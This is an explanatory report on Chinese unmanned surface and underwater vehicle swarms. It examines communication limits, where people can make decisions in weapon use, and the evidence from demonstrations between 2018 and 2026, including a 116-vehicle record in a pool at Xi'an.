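# Unmanned boat and underwater vehicle swarms in China: the trials, the research and the human role

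## What a maritime swarm is and how orders reach it

A maritime swarm is a group of crewless vessels that coordinate with one another without a person steering each one. The Chinese word for swarm is *jiqun* (集群). Chinese companies, universities and navy institutes have shown groups of unmanned boats and underwater vehicles moving together, and some of their authors have written about sending such groups to war. People still give these vessels their orders. How much a person can decide once the vessels have left depends largely on whether messages get through, how long they take and how much information they can carry.

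### Boats, underwater vehicles and swarms

An unmanned boat, often called a USV (unmanned surface vessel) in English, works on the surface and is controlled by a remote operator or its own software. Sizes vary widely. The fish-finding boat in Xinhua's *China unveils AI fish-detection vessel with autonomous navigation* (2026) is 5.7 metres long and can run for 48 hours, reporting in real time to command centres ashore and to its mothership (a ship or submarine that carries, launches, recovers or services unmanned vehicles). The "6081", a Chinese test boat, is 45 metres long and displaces 196 tonnes. In April 2026 it sailed from Zhoushan, near Shanghai, to the southern island of Hainan and back. 陈 (2026), in *活力中国调研行丨一艘无人艇的深蓝征途* (roughly, "an unmanned boat's deep-blue voyage"), gives the distance as 2,271 nautical miles, with the boat controlling itself for 96.57% of it, or all but about 78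 nautical miles.

An unmanned underwater vehicle (UUV) works submerged, and one that steers itself is also called an autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV). Uses include seabed mapping, archaeology, pipeline inspection and military reconnaissance, according to *A Survey on Sensor-based Planning and Control for Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (2026). Ma, Guo and colleagues (2023) write in *Demand and Method Discussions for Intelligent Decisions of Torpedo Attacking* that military UUVs in service generally displace at least five tonnes, citing three American designs as examples.

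SIPRI (2019), the Stockholm peace research institute, uses the word "swarm" only for separate machines that respond to one another and work together towards a shared aim. The Chinese boat builder Yunzhou Intelligence uses much the same idea in its 2021 draft prospectus for a Shanghai share listing, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书*. The company says that a swarm is not a simple sum of boats, and that boats "cooperate" when they communicate with one another, sense changes around them and act together on a complex task.

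A fleet is not a swarm if operators steer each boat, though it looks like one from the shore. Defense.info's *Swarm Robotics* compares the aerial version to the aircraft formations of a century ago, because people still do the sensing, reasoning and adapting. A display in which every unit follows a preset track also looks like a swarm but is not one. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists gives the example of the drone show at the 2018 Winter Olympics, where the drones flew a programmed pattern and did not interact.

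Steered fleets, displays and swarms respond differently when something goes wrong. If one boat in a steered fleet breaks down, its operator has to notice and the others have to work around it. In a display, the other boats continue along their tracks and leave a gap. In a swarm, the neighbouring boats exchange data, and software assigns the missing boat's place or task to another. Viewers can rarely tell which of the three a film shows if nothing goes wrong in it.

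The line between a swarm and a pre-programmed group is also less clear than the definitions suggest, since a real swarm contains plenty of programming. UNIDIR (2020), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes robots that carry a library of ready-made behaviours, from which a person picks one for the swarm to perform. The group is still a swarm if its units respond to one another while performing that behaviour. Yunzhou calls a 56-boat exercise in 2018 "semi-autonomous", a more modest description than much of what people write about swarms.

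A person gives the swarm a high-level command, such as "search this area", and algorithms then handle formation, spacing, routes and the division of tasks. Yunzhou Intelligence splits this software into two layers. The upper layer plans tasks, coordinates the formation, combines the boats' sensor data into a shared picture and resolves conflicts between the boats. The lower layer runs on each boat, where it avoids obstacles and plans the boat's movements. Some designs add a command vehicle, an unmanned member of the swarm that collects reports from the others and gives them instructions. An instruction that reaches a vehicle in such a swarm may have come from a person hours earlier, or from another machine working within limits a person set.

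SIPRI concludes that a swarm's collective behaviour limits how much control people can have over it. An operator can direct the group, but cannot follow and correct each member without turning the swarm back into a fleet of individually steered vehicles.

### The Chinese organisations

Yunzhou Tech, which trades abroad as OceanAlpha, builds unmanned boats in Zhuhai, next to Macau. Zhang Yunfei founded it in 2010, and according to the South China Morning Post it grew from a university project into China's largest company in the field. The company says it has delivered more than 4,000 boats and water-rescue robots. At the time of the prospectus, most of its business was civilian (about 77% of revenue in 2020), though it had made defence a priority since 2014 and had taken on 41 defence projects. It remains prominent in civilian work. *无人艇测绘国际标准发布 广东这家企业深度参与制定* (龙, 2026) reports that it helped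 draft ISO 25451:2026, an international standard for mapping the seabed with unmanned boats and underwater vehicles.

Northwestern Polytechnical University, in Xi'an, specialises in aviation, space and marine engineering and develops underwater vehicles. Harbin Engineering University grew out of a military engineering institute of the 1950s and is strong in shipbuilding and underwater acoustics. It has close ties to industry. Yunzhou lists it as a partner on a project that combines boats and aerial drones, and the head of Yunzhou's control software, whose field includes swarm control, studied there.

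Ma and colleagues work at the Navy Submarine Academy in Qingdao, which trains submarine officers for the navy of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. State shipbuilding institutes design ships and naval equipment. Many are part of China State Shipbuilding Corporation, which the government created in 2019 to combine its two big shipbuilding groups. One such institute is the China Ship Development and Design Center in Wuhan. Its 2021 review with the Air Force Engineering University, *Research advances in the development status and key technology* (Xie, Tao and colleagues), covers swarms in the air, on the surface and under water, and the communication, tasking and formation methods they need.

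### Radio and satellite links on the surface

A boat on the surface can use radio, mobile-phone networks near the coast, and satellites. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, so a command travels 26 km in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. Even a satellite in geostationary orbit, nearly 36,000 km up, adds about a quarter of a second each way. With a good connection, an operator can watch live video and steer the boat.

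The first limit is the curve of the Earth. High-frequency radio travels in nearly straight lines, bending slightly downward in the atmosphere, and the usual approximation for its range over open sea is

d ≈ 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂),

where d is the distance in kilometres and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. Take a small boat with an antenna 3 m above the water and a ship with one at 20 m. The square roots are 1.73 and 4.47, their sum is 6.20, and the range comes to about 26 km. Two small boats with 3 m antennas lose each other at about 14 km. Height helps a great deal, so a drone at 1,000 m could relay to the same small boat from about 137 km away.

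Those figures assume calm water and enough transmitter power. Yunzhou Intelligence says that in practice waves rock the hull, the antenna cannot stand very high and the moving sea surface interferes with the signal. Its remedy is a gateway that monitors several networks and switches to the best one or uses more than one at once.

Satellite links let orders reach boats beyond the horizon, but the boats then depend on the satellite network. In August 2025 a worldwide failure of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite network, cut off two dozen unmanned boats during a US Navy test near California and halted the work for almost an hour, according to a Reuters investigation published by Marine Link as *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026). In trials that April, controlling several vehicles at once had used so much data that the network struggled to hold a solid connection.

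Nobody was attacking those boats, but in a war an opponent would try to jam them by transmitting on the same frequencies to drown out the operator's signal. Whether jamming works depends largely on distance, because signal strength in open space falls with the square of the distance. Boats sent towards an enemy coast are therefore at a disadvantage, since they move away from their operator and closer to enemy jammers. A boat 20 km from its operator and 2 km from a jammer of equal power receives the jammer's signal a hundred times more strongly than the operator's, before accounting for directional antennas and other countermeasures.

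### Sound under water

Sea water absorbs radio. *Underwater acoustic communications* (Li, Chitre and Stojanovic, 2025) gives a range of a few metres for radio at about 10 kHz, and at most about 100 m for blue-green light in clear water. Navies broadcast to submarines near the surface with very-low-frequency radio, but this requires enormous shore stations, carries little data and does not let the submarine reply. Sound is therefore the remaining option for two-way links over longer distances.

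Sound can cross tens or hundreds of kilometres of sea, but it travels at only about 1,500 metres per second. A message takes 10 seconds to travel 15 km, and the sender waits at least 20 seconds for a reply. This delay also makes it harder for submerged vehicles to hold a formation.

Capacity is the tighter constraint. Higher frequencies can carry more data, but water absorbs them over shorter distances, so data rate falls as range increases. Li and colleagues calculate that a single 100 km hop leaves about 1 kHz of usable bandwidth, while ten relay hops of 10 km leave about 10 kHz. *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024) gives approximate frequencies of 1 to 10 kHz for long range, 10 to 100 kHz for a few kilometres, and above 100 kHz for tens of metres.

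A 100-kilobyte photograph or sonar image, small by phone standards, is 800,000 bits. At 1 kbit/s, a vehicle would need 800 seconds to send it, a little over 13 minutes, without allowing for errors or repeats. A ship making 15 knots travels about 6 km in that time.

The assumed rate is consistent with recent work, though it is at the slow end of the usual range. According to *Hierarchical Edge Computing in SAGSIN* (2026), acoustic channels typically carry 1 to 10 kbit/s, and at 10 kbit/s the image takes 80 seconds. *A Comprehensive Review of Bio-Inspired Approaches to Coordination, Communication, and System Architecture* (2026) gives a much wider range, from 10 bit/s to 100 kbit/s over distances between 100 m and 20 km. Real equipment can be near the bottom of that range. The small research vehicles in *Low-cost Multi-agent Fleet for Acoustic Cooperative Localization Research* (2025) exchange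 30 bytes every 4 seconds, or 60 bit/s. At that rate the image would take about three hours and 42 minutes.

Even these rates are unreliable. Sound reflects off the surface and the seabed, so a receiver picks up the message and its echoes together. Movement shifts the pitch of the signal. Breaking waves, ship engines and, in warm water, snapping shrimp add noise, and a vehicle can drift into a patch that little of the sound reaches. Transmitting more loudly uses more battery power and makes the signal easier for an enemy's hydrophones to detect.

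The term "slow communications" describes boats poorly, because a boat usually has either a fast link or none. It suits a submerged vehicle, whose link may work exactly as designed and still not deliver sensor data to a person in time for them to act on it.

There are ways around this, each with a drawback. A vehicle can surface and use a satellite. Ma and colleagues describe vehicles that cruise slowly at depth and surface at intervals to fix their position, send reports and receive instructions, but a vehicle is easier to find at the surface and out of contact between visits. A buoy or unmanned boat can pick up sound signals from below and pass the message on by radio, but only while it stays in place. Vehicles close together can send short bursts of data by light, so one could pass an image to another, which then carries it to the surface. Vehicles can also move to regain a lost signal.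 In the trials reported in *Sea Trial Validation of the ROS-DESERT Middleware with Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (2026), they detected the loss of the acoustic link and moved to restore it without waiting for instructions.

### Where a person can decide

Discussions of armed machines often describe a human as "in the loop" or "on the loop". Ma and colleagues, writing about underwater vehicles, use "in the loop" (*ren zai huilu zhong*, 人在回路中) to mean that a person can intervene in the weapon's release, and "on the loop" (*ren zai huilu shang*, 人在回路上) to mean that the machine releases the weapon itself while a person monitors. These definitions are looser than common English usage, in which "in the loop" often means that the weapon cannot fire without a person's approval and "on the loop" often includes the power to stop it. A reader who assumes the English meanings in a Chinese paper will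 overestimate the human role.

Engineers writing in English can also use the phrase loosely. The designers of the 30-byte research fleet say they keep an operator in the loop, but the operator's acoustic beacon in the water can only send a command to abort the mission.

Both phrases presuppose a working link at the time of the attack. Prior authorisation does not require one, because a person gives permission to act before the mission or at the last contact. That person may have thought hard about the decision and may have set narrow terms, but has not seen the situation the vehicle meets.

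It helps to ask about particular decisions instead of about "control" in general. A person can decide at five points:

| Decision | What the person settles | What it requires of the link |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Whether the vessels search, follow, wait or attack | Nothing before departure; a short message to change it later |
| Area | Where the vessels may go and where they may use weapons | Nothing before departure; new corner points fit into one or two 30-byte messages |
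| Target type | Which kinds of vessel count as targets, and how sure the software must be | Nothing before departure; a new description is hard to send by sound |
| Release | Whether to fire at this contact now | A working link at that moment, with enough capacity to show the person the contact |
| Recall | Whether to stop an attack or bring the vessels back | A working link at some point before firing, but only a few bytes |

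Release and recall are both decisions made late in a mission. A one-word order to fire or to stop can cross a 15 km acoustic link in little more than 10 seconds. Under water, the decision to fire is the harder one, because the vehicle may send back only a line of text classifying the contact, and the person giving the order may have nothing else to go on. Someone who approves on that basis is in the loop by any definition, but is mostly trusting the classifier.

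A recall order may not reach the vehicle, which cannot distinguish a lost message from one that was never sent. Somebody therefore has to decide in advance what the vehicle does when no message arrives. If permission to attack lapses unless a person renews it, the weapon is useless whenever the link fails. If permission stands until a person withdraws it, nobody can stop the attack after the link fails. For a vehicle that waits under water for days or weeks, this choice may matter more than whether the design documents put the human "in" or "on" the loop. The same choice applies to surface boats when their communications are jammed.

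### The kinds of evidence

Companies and state media produce the public demonstrations. These show real vessels on the water, but the organiser chooses the conditions and the camera angle, and viewers cannot see who or what is steering. Universities and research institutes report trials, usually with more detail about numbers and distances. A successful trial shows that the equipment worked at that time and place.

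Satellite photographs, ship-spotters, foreign analysts and the Chinese military's own media reveal vessels in shipyards and exercises. Such pictures are good evidence that a vessel exists and roughly how large it is, but they show almost nothing about its software or whether a person must approve an attack.

Readers who want the methods need the engineering papers, most of which come from universities and the state shipbuilding institutes. These papers include assumptions about delay and lost messages, sometimes in exact figures, though a method that works in simulation may never have run on a boat. Researchers at naval academies write the studies of weapon decisions, and officers and military scholars write the broader articles on how to fight with unmanned forces. These papers and articles show what their writers thought possible or desirable, but they do not describe the orders that a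 Chinese vessel carries today.

The people who sign a Chinese prospectus accept legal liability for false statements, a reason for care that doesn't apply to publicity films. Yunzhou's filing is open about money and risk, warning investors that some of its military models were still in development and might never win final approval or sell in quantity. It gives much less detail about the defence projects themselves, replacing some of the names with rows of crosses and listing one customer as "a certain ministry".

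## Public demonstrations of boat swarms, 2018 to 2026

Yunzhou built the boats used in three public demonstrations: a 56-boat formation in 2018, a six-boat interception in 2021 and a patrol exercise with the Zhuhai police in 2026. Each time, the company or Chinese state media chose what to release. The published accounts do not report a navy unit at any of these events, though foreign reports often describe them as rehearsals for naval war.

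### 56 boats off the Wanshan islands, 2018

On 15 February 2018, 81 of the company's boats, all lit up, sailed under the Hong Kong-Zhuhai-Macao Bridge during the Spring Festival Gala, the state broadcaster's New Year show. About three months later, the company tested 56 boats at the Wanshan islands, south of Hong Kong. *Oceanalph puts on tech demo* (Zhao, 2018) reported the test on 30 May, and state media released a short video the next day.

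Zhao calls the boats "miniature", and none of the press accounts gives a length. The boats looked like variants of models in Yunzhou's catalogue, according to The Defense Post's *China releases video of 56-boat drone swarm near Hong Kong*. The Chinese news site 环球网 (Huanqiu) has the fullest list of what they did: they assembled quickly, kept formation, shared out tasks during the run, changed formation, avoided obstacles together and carried on after a fault. DefenseMirror's *China Tests Unmanned 'Swarm' Boats* (2018), relaying a Shanghai news site, adds that they steered around islands and reefs and passed under bridges.

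Some of these tasks are better evidence of a swarm than others. Boats can keep formation by following preset tracks. Satellite receivers supply both position and time, so 56 boats with matching lists of positions could form a shape without exchanging messages. Islands, reefs and bridge piers are on the chart, so a planner can route boats around them in advance. Sharing out tasks and recovering from a fault would be stronger evidence, provided the engineers had not scripted those events too. 环球网 reports that the boats did both, but does not describe the faults or explain who set the tasks.

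Changing formation falls somewhere in between, because the software has to decide which boat takes which place in the new shape. With 56 boats there are about 7 × 10⁷⁴ possible assignments, far too many to try one by one. Standard methods find the assignment with the shortest total distance in a number of steps that grows roughly with the cube of the number of boats. For 56 boats that is about 176,000 steps, which a small computer can do quickly. The straight-line routes in that assignment do not cross, but real boats have length and turn slowly, so they still need spacing and rules for giving way. A computer ashore could do all this and radio each boat its place, or the boats could work it out among themselves, and the two would look the same on film.

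The video ends with the boats forming the outline of an aircraft carrier. A larger unmanned boat, apparently Yunzhou's 7.5-metre L30, runs through the outline like a fighter taking off. The boats also spelled out *junmin* (军民, "military-civilian"), a reference to joint civilian and defence development, according to Zhao (2018) in *Unmanned vessels alter sea battles*.

The carrier formation may also have had a technical purpose. According to Global Times' *Unmanned high-speed vessel achieves breakthrough in dynamic cooperative confrontation technology* (2021), the 2018 test also demonstrated small boats simulating large surface targets. A cluster of boats that looked like a large ship on radar could serve as a decoy or a practice target. But a formation that resembles a carrier from overhead might not resemble one on radar, and the article provides no radar data.

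China Daily's *Drone boats perform as fleet amid Wanshan islands* (2018) puts the previous largest drill at 40 boats and attributes it to the United States, without citing a source. Yunzhou's founder, Zhang Yunfei, instead told 环球网 that the largest publicly known military test was an American one with 13 boats. The US Office of Naval Research's *The Future Is Now* (2014) supports his figure, reporting that as many as 13 boats took part in trials on the James River in Virginia. They were under "either autonomous or remote control", so fewer than 13 may have been steering themselves.

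Yunzhou's 56 boats exceeded both figures, and the company had already used 81 at the gala. Chinese teams have continued to set records for numbers. *A Chinese team made a big splash with a drone swarm* (Hively, 2026) reports the most recent, set with 116 underwater vehicles. But the number of boats is a poor measure of difficulty. The American boats escorted a ship and then broke away to surround a simulated enemy vessel, while the Wanshan boats had no opponent.

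In its statement, the company described the "huge potential" of unmanned vessels in naval warfare and said its "shark-pack tactic" would overwhelm enemies at sea. Duy Son (2018), in *China's 'Shark Swarm' Tactics Could Be Used to Counter US Warships*, reports that the company also said research institutes would jointly develop the swarm for reconnaissance, command and combat. Zhang told 环球网 that coordinated boats would also save time on civilian work, including seabed mapping and other surveys of large areas.

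Those were plans for later systems. *Chinese Robo-Boats Swarm the South China Sea* (The National Interest, 2018) calls the event "a rudimentary demonstration" and says the boats in the video did not appear to carry weapons. Yunzhou had, however, shown an armed boat the year before.

The 2018 coverage contains almost nothing about the human role. *China tests army of tiny drone ships that can 'shark swarm' enemies* (Barnes, 2018) quotes Li Jie, a naval expert in Beijing, who expected a mothership to control a future armed version of the swarm in combat. The best evidence about the test itself is the word "semi-autonomous" in Yunzhou's later prospectus, which implies that people still did part of the work but doesn't specify which part.

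### Six boats and an intruder, 2021

In November 2021 Yunzhou released a video in which six of its high-speed boats patrol, detect an unknown vessel, track it, collect evidence, cut it off and drive it away. Global Times presents this as the defence of "Chinese sea territory" and calls the technique "dynamic cooperative confrontation".

Chasing a vessel is harder for the software than holding a formation. If an intruder crosses at 20 knots, 2 km from a boat that can reach 35 knots, and holds its course, the boat can aim ahead of it and meet it after about 135 seconds. If the intruder instead turns 90 degrees after one minute, it will be about 1.1 km from the planned meeting point by the planned meeting time. The software has to detect the turn and calculate a new course, and keep doing so throughout the chase. With six boats, it must also assign one to cut off the bow and the others to close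 the sides, and keep them from hitting one another. All of this depends on the boats sharing the same information about the target's position.

Global Times adds that throughout this the boats "can make decisions completely on their own", but does not attribute the statement to anyone at Yunzhou. The statement describes what the boats can do, which is a weaker claim than saying that nobody intervened during filming. The article does not list the decisions, but choosing a course and dividing up the blocking positions would be enough to justify the phrase in an engineer's sense. Somebody still had to send the boats to that area and define what counted as an intruder. Of the five decisions set out earlier, a person could have settled task, area and target type before departure, leaving the software to handle the chase.

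Further down, the same article is more cautious, citing unnamed industry experts who say that fast boats in high seas have trouble holding a route, staying accurate and keeping the platform steady. The experts add that cooperating boats need to solve the problems of perceiving one another, combining information and deciding on action, and that many unknown difficulties remain. The Maritime Executive's *Chinese Firm Develops Swarming Drones to "Besiege and Expel" Vessels* (2021) describes the confrontation mode as still under development.

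Global Times did not report the boats' speed. For comparison, The Maritime Executive cites an American test in 2017 in which six boats operated together at up to 35 knots. Zhang said in 2021 that his company's technology was at a similar level to the United States'. That is plausible for the task shown in the video, but it cannot be checked from the video.

### The L30 exercise off Zhuhai, 2026

On 25 March 2026 China's state broadcaster published footage of L30 boats patrolling near Zhuhai. The Chinese-language report, CCTV News (2026), *最新画面公布!首次披露无人艇编队实战化区域值守演练* (roughly, "first disclosure of a realistic area-watch exercise by an unmanned boat formation"), draws on a programme from the broadcaster's defence and military channel.

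The water command centre of the Zhuhai police plans a route, and the boats follow it to the patrol area by themselves. There they stop and scan with radar and cameras. When a vessel intrudes, the command system uses AI to draw up a response, and the boats block the intruder's course from several directions. CCTV says that "after receiving orders" (获得指令后) the group can arrange itself to surround a target and, if necessary, ram it until it can no longer move.

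Army Recognition's *China tests first autonomous maritime drone swarm* credits its pictures to CCTV and adds that human operators authorise the mission but "are not required to control each maneuver". CCTV's report does not include this statement. It is a reasonable inference from the footage, since a command terminal sends an instruction and the boats then work out their own formation and routes, but it is Army Recognition's inference and not a Chinese statement of policy.

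"Mission authorisation" also suggests one approval at the start, while CCTV's Chinese text describes at least one later order, before the boats surround the target. CCTV's wording leaves it unclear who gives that order. A police officer might read the AI's plan and approve it, which would put a person in the loop for the interception, or the command system might pass its own plan to the boats while an officer watches.

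Leaving the steering to software is unsurprising at these speeds. At its top speed of 35 knots, an L30 covers 18 metres a second, more than twice its own length. Two of them closing on a target from opposite sides approach each other at 36 metres a second, so the gap between them shrinks by 36 metres if an operator takes one second to react. Ramming is different because it is the only use of force in the exercise and could injure people aboard the other vessel. CCTV's phrase "if necessary" does not specify who decides whether to ram.

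In its coverage of the exercise, CCTV names the police command centre and interviews Deng Ke, from a Guangdong provincial research centre for unmanned boats, but mentions no navy role. Yunzhou makes the L30, though CCTV does not name the company. The evidence therefore supports police involvement with Yunzhou's boats, but not the description of the exercise as a navy trial.

Army Recognition's headline presents the swarm as a means "to counter future US naval operations", but CCTV's narration is about countering other small craft, which are hard for traditional defences to detect and stop. Deng hopes for future networks of unmanned boats, aircraft and underwater vehicles wherever China's maritime interests extend, but the footage shows a local patrol.

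CCTV gives the L30 a range of more than 300 nautical miles, while Unmanned Systems Technology, presenting the maker's video, gives 220. Unmanned Systems Technology also lists a manned driving mode, so footage of an L30 does not prove that nobody was aboard.

### The claims side by side

| | Wanshan, 2018 | Six boats, 2021 | L30 exercise, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of boats | 56 | 6 | Several; no figure |
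| Speed | No figure | "High-speed"; no figure | Up to 35 knots for the model; no figure for the exercise |
| Task | Assemble, keep and change formation, avoid obstacles, share out tasks | Patrol, track, intercept and expel | Patrol, watch an area, block and surround |
| Opponent | None | An "unknown" vessel; no details | An intruding vessel; no details |
| Sea and link conditions | Rough water, but no wave height; nothing on links | "Complex" environment; nothing on links | No details |
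| Stated human role | None at the time; Yunzhou later wrote "semi-autonomous" | None; boats "can make decisions completely on their own" | Police plan the route; boats surround a target after receiving orders |
| Source of the claim | Company statement and video, through China Daily and 环球网 | Company video, through Global Times | State television, through CCTV News |

The row on sea and link conditions has the least information. 环球网 describes surging waves at Wanshan, but waves that affect a miniature boat may not affect a patrol vessel. The only sea state it reports is for the gala, which took place in sea state 3, with waves of roughly 0.5 to 1.25 metres.

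### What an edited film leaves out

The Royal Navy (2025) released pictures of five uncrewed boats that "swarmed" around the warship HMS Tyne off Scotland while people piloted them remotely from 500 miles away. From the pictures alone, a viewer could easily have taken the boats for an autonomous swarm. Neither Yunzhou's films nor the reports on them give the number of operators standing by.

The 2021 interception may also have been scripted. Neither Global Times nor CCTV identifies who steered the "unknown" vessel. If it was Yunzhou's own boat and its skipper had agreed on a course, engineers could have planned the whole encounter in advance, including the turns. A proper test of the software would need a skipper who was free to dodge and who preferably did not work for Yunzhou.

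Editing can also hide failures. If a system completes an interception only one time in five, the chance of filming at least one success in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. None of the three sets of reports gives the number of runs, so outsiders cannot tell whether Yunzhou's system succeeded every time.

The films are least useful on communications, which matter most for the question of human control. Boats close to Zhuhai are probably within range of shore radio and mobile networks, so a person could have watched and intervened throughout. The published accounts do not report any test that cut the operator's link during a chase, which would show whether the boats carry on, wait or return. Nor do they report any test that jammed the links between the boats, which would show whether their estimates of the target's position still match.

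Chinese researchers treat communication under jamming as an open problem. In *面向大语言模型协作感知的海域通信抗干扰* (on protecting shared perception at sea against jamming), Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) at Xiamen University note that harsh radio conditions and jamming make it harder to send sensor data and feedback, which degrades the vessels' shared picture of their surroundings. The interceptions of 2021 and 2026 both depend on such a picture. A boat that loses it can still chase whatever its own radar detects, but it may approach the target from the same side as its neighbour.

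### The case for progress

The three events look like a progression. In 2018 the boats moved in relation to one another. In 2021 they also had to move in relation to a vessel outside the group, at high speed. By 2026 the task had a plausible user, the Zhuhai police, and was done with a boat whose size and top speed are public. The number of boats fell from 56 to six between the first two events while the task became harder, a sensible trade for a company that wanted to build something useful. If the intruder's movements were scripted, the case for a progression would be weaker but would still hold, because several fast boats have to converge on a moving vessel without hitting one another even when its route is known in advance.

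However, the dates of the films may make progress look faster than it was, because some of the change may be in what Yunzhou was willing to show. According to 环球网, the company had already held a multi-boat exercise and a "realistic combat" confrontation exercise in 2016, and had built a prototype "high-speed cooperative unmanned boat" for the navy by 2018. Its engineers could therefore probably do more that year than the formation at Wanshan showed. The L30 also existed in 2018, if The Defense Post correctly identified the boat in the carrier film.

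The task was not new internationally either. In the Office of Naval Research's *Autonomous Swarmboats* (2016), American boats patrolling the lower Chesapeake Bay collectively selected one boat to approach an unknown vessel. That boat classified the vessel as harmless or suspicious, and others helped to follow it while the rest kept patrolling. This is close to what CCTV described almost ten years later. The American releases are also publicity and, like the Chinese ones, omit failed runs, but they do state a human role. In 2016 a supervisor received status updates, and the 2014 release specified that a sailor would have to initiate any weapons fire. The Chinese accounts of 2018, 2021 and 2026 contain no equivalent rule, even for ramming.

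A Chinese review of boat-swarm control, *水面无人艇集群控制与博弈技术*, covers interception and encirclement among the typical tasks and still finds many challenges in networking, cooperation strategies and distributed control. These challenges don't rule out a successful exercise near the coast, but they make it less likely that the same boats would perform as well far out at sea against an opponent who jams them.

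Yunzhou's latest public showing was of a single boat, the 20-metre *Yaoguang*. It appeared at the Zhuhai airshow in December 2026 and patrolled the surrounding waters, according to 蕃新聞's *50噸級無人艇「瑤光」號亮相珠海 最高航速50節、續航5000海里* (2026). The boat displaces about 50 tonnes, has a stated top speed of 50 knots and takes interchangeable equipment, including a module for working with aerial drones. The patrol was a real security job, but the report does not describe a group of boats or explain who was supervising the *Yaoguang*.

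## Underwater trials, from one vehicle to 116

Boats patrolling near Zhuhai are close enough to shore for an operator to take over by radio. A submerged vehicle usually has no radio link, so its own software is more likely to control what it does in a trial. Two Chinese trials have drawn most of the attention. In 2010, a single vehicle from Harbin Engineering University reportedly found a mock submarine and fired a practice torpedo at it without human instruction. In 2026, 116 small vehicles swam together in a pool in Xi'an.

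### The record in Xi'an

The Xi'an trial took place on the evening of 29 August 2026 in an outdoor swimming pool at Northwestern Polytechnical University. Tianhe Haifang, a subsidiary of the local company Tianhe Defense, developed and built the vehicles and ran the trial with the university. According to 马 (2026), in *116艘水下自主航行器同时航行创下吉尼斯世界新纪录* (roughly, "116 autonomous underwater vehicles sailing at once set a new Guinness record"), timing began at 17:56:02 and ended at 18:30:22, after the group had covered more than 500 metres. A Guinness adjudicator, Xiong Wen, watched with professors from two other Xi'an universities. Guinness later certified the record for the most autonomous underwater vehicles sailing at the same time.

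This is better evidence than Yunzhou's films because outside witnesses saw it. They could count the vehicles, time the run and watch for anyone holding a remote control, but they could not tell from the poolside how the software chose each movement.

The vehicle, the TH-618, is 61.5 cm long and weighs 5.14 kg. 冯 (2026) reports in *西北工业大学116艘水下自主航行器实现同步编队航行 创吉尼斯世界纪录* that it uses ordinary smartphone hardware, including a phone camera, for sensing and control. Several thrusters let it hover, turn on the spot and move straight up or down. The 116 vehicles together weigh just under 600 kg.

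The timed run lasted 2,060 seconds, which over 500 m gives an average speed of at least 0.24 m/s, or about half a knot. The group went further than 500 m, but neither account gives the full distance. At 0.24 m/s, a TH-618 takes two and a half seconds to move its own length. 冯 also lists a maximum range of 30 km and an endurance of more than eight hours. If both describe the same journey, the vehicle can cruise at up to about 1 m/s, roughly four times the speed of the record run. Slow swimming gives the software more time to correct mistakes, and a collision at half a knot does little damage.

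People chose the route in advance and put the vehicles into the water one after another. 冯 writes that nobody controlled them after that. Of the five decisions set out earlier, people had therefore made two, the task and the area, before the start. Of the other three, only stopping the run arose, and somebody could do that by hand in a swimming pool.

The 116 vehicles were a swarm if they used their cameras to follow one another. According to both Chinese accounts, "real-time visual perception" kept them in formation, which suggests that they did. But a camera can also follow the lines or tiles on a pool floor. If every vehicle did that on the same timetable, the group would stay in formation without any vehicle responding to another. The Guinness category does not distinguish between the two methods, since it counts vehicles sailing at the same time. Holding one vehicle back in mid-run would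 have been a simple test, because in a swarm its neighbours should slow down or close the gap. 冯 says a TH-618 that is lightly bumped can recognise the problem, free itself and return to its place, but the article does not mention whether this happened during the record run.

### Why sight works in a pool

If the vehicles did watch one another with cameras, they avoided the acoustic link. They could instead have reported their positions by sound, taking turns on one channel at the pace of the research fleet mentioned earlier, which sends 30 bytes every 4 seconds. A full round of 116 reports would then have taken 464 seconds, nearly eight minutes, and each vehicle would have swum about 113 m between its own reports. Faster modems would shorten the round, but the hard walls of a pool also produce strong echoes. Cameras take many pictures a second, all 116 can work at once, and the vehicles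 being watched don't have to transmit anything.

One common way to judge distance with a single camera is to measure how large a familiar object appears. The relation is

w = f × W / Z,

where w is the object's width in the picture in pixels, f is the camera's focal length in pixels, W is the object's real width and Z is its distance. A TH-618 is 20 cm wide. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a neighbour 3 m ahead fills 67 pixels, and at 4 m it fills 50. The software can speed up when the neighbour shrinks and slow down when it grows. The Chinese accounts do not describe the method the vehicles used, but this one would run easily on a phone.

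Spacing of about 3 m is realistic for the record. The accounts do not give the pool's size, but if it measured 50 by 25 m, 116 vehicles spread evenly at one depth would each have about 11 square metres and be roughly 3.3 m from their neighbours.

Sea water makes the same task much harder because it absorbs and scatters light. The share of light that travels a distance z directly to the camera is e^(−cz), where c depends on the water. Typical textbook values of c are about 0.15 per metre for clear ocean, 0.4 for coastal water and 2.2 for a murky harbour. Over 3 m, about 64% of the light gets through in clear ocean, 30% near the coast and 0.1% in the harbour, where the camera effectively can't see the neighbouring vehicle. The record run also finished before sunset. Deeper or at night, the vehicles would need lamps, which would make them easier to find.

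Water movement is another difficulty. Many tidal currents run faster than half a knot. A steady current leaves the formation intact but pushes the whole group off its route. Waves and eddies move neighbouring vehicles in different directions, and a vehicle that loses sight of the others has no obvious way to find them again.

The vehicle's own navigation would not be much help there. 冯 gives its accuracy as 5% or better. If that means 5% of the distance travelled, as such figures usually do, a TH-618 could be 25 m out after 500 m and 1.5 km out after its maximum 30 km. An error of 25 m is half the length of a large pool, so the vehicles either did much better than their specification or corrected their position against something in view. Open water has no walls to use for this, and the bottom is often out of view.

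Even when the vehicles follow one another by sight, a person who wants to redirect or recall the group still has to get an order to at least one of them. The others could then copy its turns, so the order might spread without further messages. The Xi'an run followed a preset route and did not test this.

Hively calls the record more than a gimmick and reads it as geopolitical "swagger". 马 describes it as an important *shizhan* (实战) breakthrough, a word that can mean "real combat" or, more loosely, "real conditions". The record was set in a swimming pool, so neither sense fits very well. Olivier (2026), in *116 drones sous-marins chinois dans le grand bain, c'est un record*, asks the more useful question of how the vehicles would manage at sea. Still, 116 cheap machines finished a 34-minute run without anyone steering them, and the developers now have a small vehicle that one person can launch.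 The university team behind the technology, led by Chen Jianfeng, can also draw on other methods from more than 20 years of work on underwater sensing, including acoustic communication and detection.

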